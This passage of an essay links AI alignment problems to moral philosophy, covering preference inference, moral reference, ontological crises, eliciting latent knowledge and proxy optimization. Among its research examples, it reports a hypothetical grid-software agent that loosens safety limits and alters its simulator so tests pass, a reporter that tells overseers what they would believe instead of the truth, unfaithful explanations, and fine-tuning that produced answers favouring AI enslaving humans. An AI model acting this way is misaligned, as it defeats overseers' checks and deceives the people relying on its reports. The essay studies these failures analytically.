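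The mirror-image argument is very solid unless the programming language is a strange one in which reversal is hard to write. The case is weaker for the claim that the sensible explanation is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined "sensible", and they support it with evidence about human error. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include a great many such facts. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

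### What the theorem adds to Lewis

A proof can settle an old question without raising a new one. The ancient Greeks asked how to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, and people looked for a method for some two thousand years. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that there isn't one.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is mostly an answer of this kind. They give the machine perfect knowledge of behaviour, as Lewis gave his interpreter perfect knowledge of Karl, so the result doesn't depend on a shortage of data or computing power. Philosophers already knew that behaviour leaves desires underdetermined. The theorem shows that favouring simpler interpretations can't replace the missing principles, and that the rival interpretations can be exact opposites. This would hardly have surprised Lewis. His principle of Rationalization immediately excludes the anti-rational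 hater, and the theorem supports his view that an interpreter needs such principles.

The theorem is also narrower than Lewis's problem, because his interpreter could examine Karl's brain. A brain scan might show that the man's pleasure circuits become active when he eats chocolate. This would be useful evidence only if we already assume that those circuits are connected to what he wants. Lewis was trying to supply this kind of principle, one for deciding which physical states count as desires.

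Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison with ethics is loose. "He wants chocolate" describes a man without implying that he ought to have any. Someone makes a judgement about how he ought to choose only when they call one of his choices a mistake. Academic ethicists had discussed Hume's gap at length, but the philosophers and economists who studied interpretation and choice were the ones who had asked what behaviour shows about desire. If alignment researchers reinvented earlier work on this topic, it was mainly the work of those philosophers and economists, not that of ethicists.

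A programmer who accepts the theorem still has to decide which assumptions to give the machine, much as people who still want to trisect an angle have to decide which other tools to allow, such as a ruler with two marks on it. She cannot simply use Lewis's own principles. Charity tells an interpreter to compare Karl's desires with "what we desire", and an interpreter who already has desires can use that advice. A machine has no such standard until someone provides one, and Lewis did not say how to write it down. By the test for a descendant question, her question descends from Lewis's problem, which belongs to the philosophy of mind.

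### Assumptions someone has to supply

Armstrong and Mindermann still see some hope, because people interpret one another all the time and often agree about who is being irrational. If simplicity and observation can't explain this, people must share some further assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A programmer could give a machine such assumptions too, for example that people who wince at every mouthful probably dislike what they are eating, or that a choice someone regrets the next day was probably a mistake.

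Such rules exclude the anti-rational hater quite easily, but they are less reliable in ordinary cases. A man who regrets leaving a party early may have been right to leave and just be feeling lonely. Training a language model on people's rankings of its answers also relies on an assumption of this kind, since developers treat the rankings as noisy evidence of which answers are better. If people tend to rank a confident answer above a correct one, the reward model will score confidence as if people valued it.

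Behavioural welfare economics had run into the same difficulty. Economists in this field accept that people make systematic mistakes but still want policies to give people what they prefer, so they try to work out what someone would choose without the mistakes. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that this method treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe the inner agent exists.

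A cafeteria customer takes cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. An economist who wants to correct for the customer's mistake has to know which choice was the mistake. But the customer may have reasoned well both times and felt like having whatever he saw first. In that case he has no hidden preference to discover. This is a deeper problem than the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which assumes that the customer has a reward function and shows that nobody can identify it. A programmer who adds assumptions until the machine gives a single answer may be deciding what the customer wants instead of finding out.

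*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also denies that preferences are basic. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, sometimes on the spot, and that a single number for each outcome leaves most of this out. Suppose the man buys chocolate because his late wife loved it. A reward of 1 for chocolate predicts his usual order as well as that reason does. But if the shop starts selling the lavender cakes she liked even more, only the reason suggests he might switch.

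They therefore propose that machines learn the concepts people use when making choices, such as loyalty or good manners. They also suggest that many apparent mistakes are sensible ways of saving time and effort. Someone who takes the first decent jam on a long shelf, for example, may value her time more than finding the perfect jam. If so, a machine would have fewer planners to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to put into practice.

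Replacing numbers with reasons makes the description of the man more accurate, but it doesn't make his values easier to infer from his behaviour. It adds possible explanations, since his purchases fit grief, habit and a sweet tooth equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the task easier by changing what the machine has to learn. They want an AI assistant to follow standards that the people affected have agreed on for assistants, much as a good pharmacist follows the standards of pharmacy without fully understanding each customer. The pharmacist still has to work out what a customer means by "something for my head", but mistakes about one request are easier to notice and correct than mistakes about everything a person values.

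### Cases nobody has judged

Even a machine that interpreted all our past judgements correctly would meet new situations. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argued in a 2026 essay that dealing with them is a large part of philosophy. People learn a concept such as honesty or manipulation from a limited range of cases. Philosophers then ask how it applies to strange ones, and adjust their principles and intuitions until the two agree. AI systems will have to extend many concepts in this way. The AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers the same problem with everyday examples, such as whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

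Learning what people value is harder when nobody has yet judged the case than it was with the black coffee. The house guest could buy milk because her host already had a preference about his coffee. In the new case, Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral concepts, but people may still care that a machine extends them in the way they would endorse. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, and he compares the task to bringing someone up in a culture.

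Carlsmith's most worrying example is manipulation. An advanced AI could influence people in ways no human has tried, and a person or an AI would have to decide which of these are acceptable. If the AI's idea of manipulation differs slightly from ours, it might persuade us that there is no difference. Carlsmith doesn't claim that everything depends on such subtleties. We don't need philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives, and an AI that is unsure about a hard case can often ask.

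Moral philosophers have been extending concepts to strange cases since Socrates, so the activity isn't new. Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems to be able to extend concepts as we do, so his main concern is whether they would be disposed to. An ethics teacher has a similar concern about her students, but she can rely on their having grown up among people.

Language models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up human habits of judgement, but recent evidence is mixed. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several models moral dilemmas and compared their answers with those of a sample of Americans. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A person who opposed a plan when asked "Should I do it?" but supported it when asked "Should I refrain?"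 would not seem to have a settled view to extend. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Another experiment from 2025 shows that what a model learns from a behaviour can depend heavily on the reason for it. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about a fifth of its answers were plainly malicious, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. When they repeated the training with the same insecure code, but had the user in each example ask for it for a class on computer security, the malicious answers almost disappeared.

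## Moral reference: what a value points to when the picture of the world changes

Teaching a machine to use moral words as people do doesn't settle what those words refer to. This question is an old one in metaethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with what morality is. A theory of moral reference is an account of what in the world, if anything, a word such as "good" refers to, and what makes it refer to that.

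### Good on another planet

One well-known answer starts from the word "water". People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. On a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made popular in the 1970s, they were talking about H₂O all along, because that was what they drank and washed in. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth whose rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup, which he called XYZ. People there mean XYZ when they say "water", so if one of them argued with a visitor from Earth over whether a glass of XYZ was water, they wouldn't really be disagreeing, because each would be using the word for a different liquid.

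Richard Boyd applied this idea to ethics in 1988. He held that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word. Roughly, the property influences what people call good in a way that makes their judgements about it more accurate over time. Boyd thought this property was a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, shared work and control over one's own life, along with the customs that help these support one another. A village that calls feuding good may stop doing so after noticing that feuds leave everyone frightened and hungry. The effect of feuds on the villagers' needs has then made their use of the word more accurate, even if none of them has a theory of what "good" means.

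From 1991, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a version of Putnam's story against Boyd. They called it Moral Twin Earth.

1. Suppose a consequentialist theory describes the property that regulates moral words on Earth. We tend, in the end, to call acts right when they have the best results.
2. On Moral Twin Earth people feel guilt more readily and sympathy less, and a theory of strict duties describes what regulates their moral words. They otherwise use the words as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame.
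3. If Boyd is right, "right" refers to one property here and another there, just as "water" does.
4. An Earthling says it is right to break a promise in order to help two strangers, and a Twin Earther says it isn't. On Boyd's view both statements are true, so the two don't disagree.
5. But they do seem to disagree, because they are arguing about what to do. Neither would give up the argument after learning the history of the other's word.
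6. Causal regulation therefore doesn't determine what "right" refers to.

The argument depends on step 5. Janice Dowell objected in 2016 that speaking English well doesn't qualify anyone to judge what words mean in an imaginary language, so our impression of a disagreement is weak evidence.

Frank Jackson argued in 1998 that moral words get their reference from the whole network of moral belief. A new employee might keep hearing colleagues mention "the Duke", who approves expenses, sits by the lift and is feuding with the accounts department. She can work out who he is by finding the person who fits most of this description. Jackson thought we could work out what "right", "fair" and "blame" refer to in the same way, all at once. We collect what people believe about them, including which acts are right, how rights relate to duties and how moral judgements motivate people, and each word refers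 to the property that best fits its place in the network. He meant the network as it would be after much more criticism and debate, which he called mature folk morality.

This helps with Moral Twin Earth, because two communities that share most of the network could be discussing the same thing and eventually converge on it. Horgan and Timmons replied in 2009 that two mature moralities might still differ. Jackson had already accepted that, without convergence, "right" would have to be relative to a community.

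Neither theory gives a programmer much guidance. Developers train language models partly on people's rankings, so approval regulates how a model uses "good". If we apply Boyd's theory to the model, its "good" may refer to whatever the rankers tend to approve of. If they tend to approve of a harmful plan, the model could call that plan good and be speaking truly in its own language.

### What Newton meant by "mass"

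Hartry Field asked in 1973 what happens to the reference of a scientific word when a better theory replaces the one it came from. His example was Newton's "mass", which could refer to either of two quantities in Einstein's physics. Proper mass is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass grows with speed. An object with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms when it moves past an observer at 60% of the speed of light. For an airliner at cruising speed, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton had no reason to distinguish them.

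Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that mass doesn't depend on who measures it, which is true only of proper mass. Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two Newton meant, and that his word "partially denoted" both. A sentence of Newton's is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

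A historian can accept "neither" as an answer. But suppose an automatic gate has instructions from Newton's day to stop anything with a mass above 1.2 kilograms, and Field's fast object approaches it. The gate should stop the object on one reading of "mass" and let it through on the other. Field's theory explains why the instruction is unclear, but the gate will still either stop the object or let it through.

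### A corridor with an extra square

In AI research, an agent's ontology is the set of objects and properties it uses to describe the world. If the agent replaces its ontology, its goal may no longer make sense. This is called an ontological crisis, after de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The paper's first example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent knows only classical physics, in which temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new description of the world may not mention atoms at all.

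One could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't change when the agent's model of physics does. De Blanc rejected this because designers care about the room's temperature, not the thermometer's reading, and an agent that cares only about readings may tamper with the instrument.

He proposed a translation instead. Let *U* be the utility function over the old states. The agent needs a map *φ* that takes each new state to the old states it most resembles, with a probability for each. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average

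*U*′(*s*) = Σ *φ*(*t* | *s*) × *U*(*t*),

where *t* ranges over the old states. The map runs from new to old because only the old states have utilities.

To find *φ*, de Blanc had a computer search for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that would let each model stand in for the other as well as possible. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses that model to predict what moving left will do, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as from the new model. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also agree.

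He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The third column below comes from the best map found in ten runs of the search. The fourth shows what the same map would give if the old squares had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

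| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if the old squares were worth 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent walks to the fifth square, which seems right, although "the right-hand end" and "three steps from the left-hand end" described the same place in the old corridor and describe different places in the new one. Newton's "mass" similarly had two possible referents that he could not tell apart. The search selects the end because the agent can see that it is at an end. A designer who wanted the agent three steps from the door on the left would have written the same utilities, and the agent would have gone to the wrong square. De Blanc mentions stopping one square short, but thinks it less plausible.

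He acknowledged that the method is ad hoc, works only for models with a finite number of states, and is not tractable for large ones. He hoped to get others to think about the problem.

### Diamonds and isotopes

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), researchers at MIRI, made the problem more concrete in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how to find the things a goal mentions inside a model of the world when the goal and the model use different ontologies. They used diamond as an example to set aside harder questions about what is worth wanting.

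Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* develops the example with programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. They build an agent whose model of the world contains carbon atoms as basic units, and tell it to maximize the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four others. The agent has unlimited computing power, so any failure comes from the goal or the model.

If the agent can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, it can never discover that the programmers were wrong. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating them. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the simulation, and its behavior in our world would be unpredictable.

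If the agent can change its ontology, it will learn that carbon nuclei have six protons and that most also have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds but is heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The agent has to decide whether carbon-14 is carbon. Suppose it can make either a diamond of 1,000 ordinary atoms or one of 1,100 atoms, 200 of them carbon-14. If all carbon counts, it should make the second. If only ordinary carbon counts, it should make the first, because the second contains at most 900 atoms of the right kind.

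A chemist would classify carbon-14 as carbon, but someone buying an engagement ring might not want a radioactive diamond. For this reason, Arbital says that rewriting a goal to fit a new picture of the world can decide a question of value. It compares carbon-14 with chimpanzees. If we care about persons and then learn that minds have parts, we have to decide how much to care about an animal that has some of those parts.

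A companion page, Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, defines carbon as any nucleus with six protons "and any number of neutrons". This definition includes every isotope of carbon, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written it. A language model trained on chemistry textbooks would probably handle isotopes sensibly, because the textbooks also show how people came to talk about them. But the textbooks contain nothing about how people will react to future discoveries.

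### Caring about ghosts

In 2020 John Wentworth described a more general version of the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about latent variables, the things in their model of the world that they infer and don't directly observe, such as whether a smiling stranger is happy. They also want the stranger to actually be happy, not just look happy. An AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible futures may learn only that they prefer not to hear about massacres.

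To do better, an AI has to find what in the real world corresponds to each hidden quantity in the person's model of the world. For "tree" this seems possible, because trees form a pattern that even an alien could recognize. But someone may care about the happiness of ghosts. If the AI reasons with that person's model, it will make false predictions, but a better model won't contain the thing they care about.

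A woman leaves rice out every evening for her grandfather's ghost. If she stopped believing in ghosts, she might stop leaving the rice, keep doing it to remember him, or give the rice to a neighbour. The first comment under Wentworth's post argues that no general formula should choose for her, and that since people revise their picture of the world all the time, an AI should learn which ways of revising it they endorse. This is sensible, but the AI would have to infer from her past revisions how she would want to handle a new one, which has all the difficulties of inferring preferences from behaviour.

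Moral philosophers had considered the possibility that "good", like "ghost", refers to nothing. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people who make moral judgements claim to describe objective values, and that there are none, so the judgements are false. Some later writers recommended that people who accept this drop their moral vocabulary, while Richard Joyce suggested in 2001 that we might keep it as a useful fiction. Academic ethicists were working on an ontological crisis without considering machines.

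### Asking the machine what it knows

If the machine has a better model of the world than we do, perhaps it could translate for us. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a model to report what it knows about events that people can't see. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated equipment. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. A plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake could look perfect on video, but to predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have taken the theft into account.

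The owners therefore add a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. At least two reporters would pass this training:

- The *direct translator* works out what the AI's own model implies about the diamond. If the AI's model tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and puts the answer in the owners' terms.
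- The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. If a fake has replaced the diamond and nobody can tell, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is there. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

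Kripke had described a similar problem in 1982. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 may have meant addition by "plus", or may have meant a rule that matches addition for those numbers and otherwise gives 5. Their past sums fit both. Kripke wanted to know what makes it true that they meant addition, whereas Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would reliably produce the translator.

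Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. The developers never observe whether the sun was out, so they can't directly reward honest answers about sunshine. Such training could still produce an honest agent, and the theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of the system.

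The vault is an easier case than the ghost in one respect, because Christiano and colleagues chose questions with straightforward answers. Everyone agrees on what it means for a diamond to be missing. We could learn from a perfect translator that the atoms are carbon-14, but not whether to count them as diamond.

### Is this only the philosophy of language?

A philosopher of language could reasonably call all this her subject applied to machines. Field showed how a term can split when a theory changes. Friedrich Waismann had gone further in 1945, arguing that most ordinary concepts have "open texture". However completely we define "gold", some discovery could still leave us unsure whether to apply the word. He imagined a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation, which is close to the case of carbon-14.

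Mark Wilson added in 1982 that the answer may depend on chance. He described islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one in flight, they call it a bird, but if they first find it crashed in the jungle with people living inside, they call it a house. Either way, they think they are using the old word as they always have. The order of events can help determine what a word covers, just as the order of facts could change the result of Yudkowsky's procedure for working out what a person wants.

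The reply is right that alignment writers did not discover that words can fail to fit a new picture of the world, and that de Blanc's corridor is a simpler case than Newton's "mass". But Field already knew the theory that replaced Newton's, so he could use Einstein's physics to say which quantities Newton might have meant. An engineer has to write a rule now for an agent to follow when it discovers something nobody anticipated, and "partly one, partly the other" doesn't specify what the agent should do.

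Legislators had faced the forward-looking part of the problem too. H. L. A. Hart took up Waismann's idea and discussed a by-law banning vehicles from a park. Its drafters were thinking of cars and may never have considered roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought no legislature could settle every case in advance, so judges must use discretion. Legislators therefore write rules for situations they can't foresee, much as the engineer does, and rely on a person to complete them.

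The engineer could copy judges who refer doubtful cases to the legislature by having the agent refer such cases to its programmers. This would often work, and a cautious designer would want it. But the agent has to recognize that a case is doubtful, and after a large enough change in its picture of the world, it may also have trouble finding the programmers. Judges don't have this second problem, because they don't need to define "legislature" in terms of particles. Arbital gives the example of an agent whose instructions describe programmers as made of carbon atoms, but which now finds only quantum fields.

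By the earlier test, this is a descendant question. Field's answer would satisfy a historian but doesn't meet the engineer's condition, and any answer that does must settle cases Field could leave open. The question comes more from the philosophy of language and the philosophy of law than from ethics. Boyd and Jackson were asking what makes moral words refer to the things they refer to, and the engineer's needs don't show that either was wrong. The closest precedent in ethics is the question of what to do if Mackie is right, but the people who asked it already knew the new theory, as Field did.

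### Strict words and loose ones

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Arvan describes three ways builders could set the meaning of a machine's moral words and argues that each leads to trouble.

- *Strict meanings.* The programmers define "harm" exactly. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot rescues a man from a sinking car instead of a child because his chance of survival is slightly higher, and the man is horrified.
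- *Flexible meanings.* The machine may interpret the words itself. Even Kant scholars disagree about whether treating someone as more than a means requires their actual consent or only that they could consent. A machine with that much freedom could find a reading that permits something terrible.
- *Learned meanings.* The machine picks up the words from how people behave. People steal and kill, and a more capable learner might do so on a larger scale.

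Anyone who writes rules faces the dilemma between the first two options, as Hart's by-law shows. The engineer's difficulty is greater because the machine may search for loopholes more thoroughly than any park visitor. Arvan thinks people imagine possible pasts and futures and renegotiate the meaning of moral rules with one another, and he would have machines do the same. This gives up on fixing the meaning in advance. The diamond maximizer suggests he is right to do so, since its strict definition failed because of a fact that nobody writing it could have known.

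Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, thinks moral categories can also shift because of what the machine does. His first example is "transparency". A developer trains a system to explain its reasoning clearly, and it learns to give convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. His second is "consent". An assistant always asks permission, but its users trust it so much that they agree to things they would once have refused. In each case, he argues, one concept has split into two, and the original instruction doesn't specify which one is meant because the distinction "did not exist" when someone wrote it.

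That claim is too strong for both examples. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason, so psychologists already knew that a plausible explanation can be false. Long before computers existed, English judges were also setting aside gifts that people had made under the influence of a trusted adviser. The distinctions were already available, and a developer who wrote "consent" had not said which kind she meant.

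Spizzirri's weaker point still holds. A rule that nobody needed to make more precise can become ambiguous once a system acts on it at scale, and new data about what people call "consent" may mix the two senses. Newton's "mass" also became ambiguous only when physicists considered very fast objects. But unlike Newton's theory, Spizzirri's system helps create the cases its instructions don't cover, and it may do so by changing what its users value. He says specifying values becomes a problem when the specification is no longer open to revision.

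### An old argument about evolution

When we revise our moral words, we assume that we have some idea of what they should track. Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge that assumption. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain them with a story based on one by Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection shaped our values much as the pill shaped your belief. It favoured values that helped our ancestors have children, whether or not those values were correct. Sharon Street made an influential case of this kind in 2006.

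The arguments are very controversial, and Dale and Saad don't claim that they succeed. They point out that writers on alignment had not discussed them, even though the most ambitious version would make alignment hopeless. If evolution has left us deeply and incurably wrong about value, we shouldn't give a machine our values. We also couldn't tell it to follow whatever moral theory is true, because we would be relying on the same faulty judgement to choose that instruction. More modest versions cast doubt on only particular values. For example, an argument against our tendency to favour our own species might leave us unsure how to weigh people against AI systems.

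Whether natural selection tracked moral truth does not depend on what anyone builds, so the central argument applies to alignment unchanged, as do the replies to it. Someone who accepts Boyd's theory can say that if "good" refers to what meets human needs, then a history in which those needs shaped our use of the word is a reason to trust that use. A critic can answer with Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants could say the same about their own word. On this topic, the charge that alignment raises the same question as academic ethics is correct, although alignment writers had neglected the question rather than reinvented it.

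Dale and Saad identify one problem that a moral philosopher working alone would not have. A machine might come across a debunking argument, find it convincing and change its values, even if the argument is unsound. A philosophy student who becomes convinced in a seminar that morality is an illusion usually treats her flatmates much as before, but nobody knows whether a machine's behavior would stay the same.

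## Robustness to optimization: from counterexamples to goals that fail when pursued

A goal can go wrong when a powerful machine pursues it, even if the goal's meaning stays fixed. The goal of short calls went wrong this way once the call-centre staff tried hard enough to shorten them. Moral philosophers had been testing theories in a similar way for decades, by imagining someone who follows a theory to its extreme.

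### The world-exploder and the utility monster

Karl Popper proposed replacing the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all". In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) replied by imagining a ruler who has a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and Popper's principle would give the ruler a duty to use it. Smart thought we would all call this wicked.

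Popper had other principles, including a ban on tyranny, which might seem to forbid the ruler from using the weapon. Smart answered that we oppose even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and there would be no long run after the weapon was used. The ban fails in this extreme case because the reasons for it were drawn from ordinary cases.

Smart also granted that Popper's principle has some advantages in politics, since people agree more readily about evils than about goods. A government that can build drains and hospitals may do well by trying to reduce suffering, but the principle becomes dangerous when the government acquires the weapon. Smart called his example fanciful, "though unfortunately much less so than it might have seemed in earlier times".

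In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a creature that gets far more pleasure from everything than anyone else. If an apple gives you one unit of pleasure and gives the monster a hundred, and the monster never tires of apples, maximizing total pleasure means giving it every apple and letting everyone else go hungry.

Derek Parfit made a similar point about numbers of people in 1984 with his repugnant conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, it holds that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of 1 trillion, while 1.1 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 1.1 trillion. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant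 Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit was still trying to avoid the conclusion, and defended the view that some goods are better than any quantity of certain lesser ones.

### Finding the worst case

Moore and Gottlieb's class slides, *Alignment*, turn this kind of argument into a game. One team gets a principle such as "Make the worst-off as well-off as possible" and looks for a bad result that satisfies it to the letter. The other team rewrites the principle to rule that result out. A philosophy seminar already works much like this, but the students stop when they have thought of a bad result.

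Alignment writers claim that optimization turns counterexamples into a practical problem. A counterexample shows that a goal has a bad maximum, but an optimizer searches for that maximum and, if it is capable enough, brings it about. A utilitarian can dismiss Nozick's utility monster because nobody is likely to meet one, but a machine told to maximize pleasure might build one.

This difference matters less for a true theory. If programmers could write down exactly what is good, a machine that maximized it would do what is best, and if the outcome looked monstrous to us, we would be mistaken. Robustness is therefore an extra requirement for theories that only approximate what is good. It still matters a great deal, because values are so hard to compute and learn that a machine will almost certainly have an approximation.

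A designer therefore often has to use a proxy that she already knows is wrong. She needs to know how bad the results will get as the search becomes more powerful, and she can't learn that from a counterexample.

### What a high score predicts

Suppose an employer tests job applicants, and each applicant's score, *S*, is the sum of ability, *V*, and luck, *E*. Ability and luck are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an applicant scores 4, the employer should expect an ability of only 2. Ability and luck vary equally, so on average each contributed half of the score. In general, if σ²ᵥ and σ²ₑ are the variances of ability and luck,

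expected *V* given *S* = σ²ᵥ / (σ²ᵥ + σ²ₑ) × *S*.

An employer who takes the 4 at face value will be disappointed. But testing more applicants still raises the average ability of the top scorer, from about 1.1 with ten applicants to about 2.7 with 10,000.

Now suppose one applicant in 1,000 has stolen the answer sheet. These cheaters have average ability but score far higher than any honest applicant could. If ten people apply, there is a 99% chance that none of them cheated. If 10,000 apply, about ten will have cheated, and one of them will almost certainly get the top score. The expected ability of the person she hires then falls from 2.7 to 0, the same as if she had chosen at random.

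The answer sheet is a simple stand-in for heavy-tailed error, in which huge errors are much more common than on a bell curve. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved in 2024 that when a reward has errors of this kind, a system can get arbitrarily high reward while staying close to its original behaviour and doing no more good than before. The reward models they tested seemed to have lighter tails, so the result is a warning about what could happen rather than a description of those models.

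### The lessons nobody tests

A proxy can also leave out something valuable altogether. Suppose a head teacher divides 100 lessons between arithmetic and music. Pupils gain less from each extra lesson in a subject they already study a lot, so the true value of *a* arithmetic lessons and *b* music lessons is

√*a* + √*b*, where *a* + *b* = 100.

The ministry tests only arithmetic, so the school's score depends on *a* alone.

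| Arithmetic lessons | Music lessons | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

As the head teacher increases arithmetic lessons from 20 to 50, the test score and the pupils' education both improve, and anyone who checked would conclude that the test was working. At 80 lessons, the education is only as good as it was at 20. Giving up the last music lesson lowers the true value by almost 1, more than the whole gain from the first thirty added arithmetic lessons.

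This is a smaller version of an example in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In that example, the designers of a content recommendation service care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens if the proxy includes any other two of the four goods.

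They proved that if the optimization converges, it drives every omitted good to its minimum. If any music were left, the head teacher could raise the score by swapping a little of it for arithmetic, so the score would not yet be at its maximum.

How much harm this does depends on how far the omitted goods can fall. The school can't teach fewer than zero music lessons, so the true value stops falling at 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Loosely, states of the world that are too extreme in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough.

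They also looked at two remedies. If the machine could keep every omitted good at its current level, any gain on the proxy would be a real gain, but it is hard to protect things nobody has listed. People could instead revise the proxy as they go, as the ministry would if it started testing music once arithmetic reached 50. This works in their model if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing its goal.

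A proxy can do as much harm by including too much as by leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that adds a small reward for something useful only as a means. In its main example, reaching the real goal gives a reward of *M*, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying with the means gives an average reward of *M*/20 per step. If the long wait lasts 1,000 steps, going for the goal averages only about *M*/1,000 per step, so an optimizer stays with the means and never reaches the goal. John Stuart Mill described the human version in 1861, observing that people first want money for what it buys and may come to want it for itself.

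### Why patches run out

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a capable agent has too many loopholes available for anyone to forbid them all in advance, even though a designer can close each one once it is discovered. They describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a reading looks dangerous, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

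They therefore asked how much a designer would have to tell the agent about her preferences to keep it safe. Their answer has the form

information needed ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*.

Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the circumstances it might face. *D* is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. If *p* is one in a million, the designer has to identify about a million safe outcomes, because most of them will be unattainable. Under the same conditions, a machine that acts at random does little harm; a robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, falls over and stays there.

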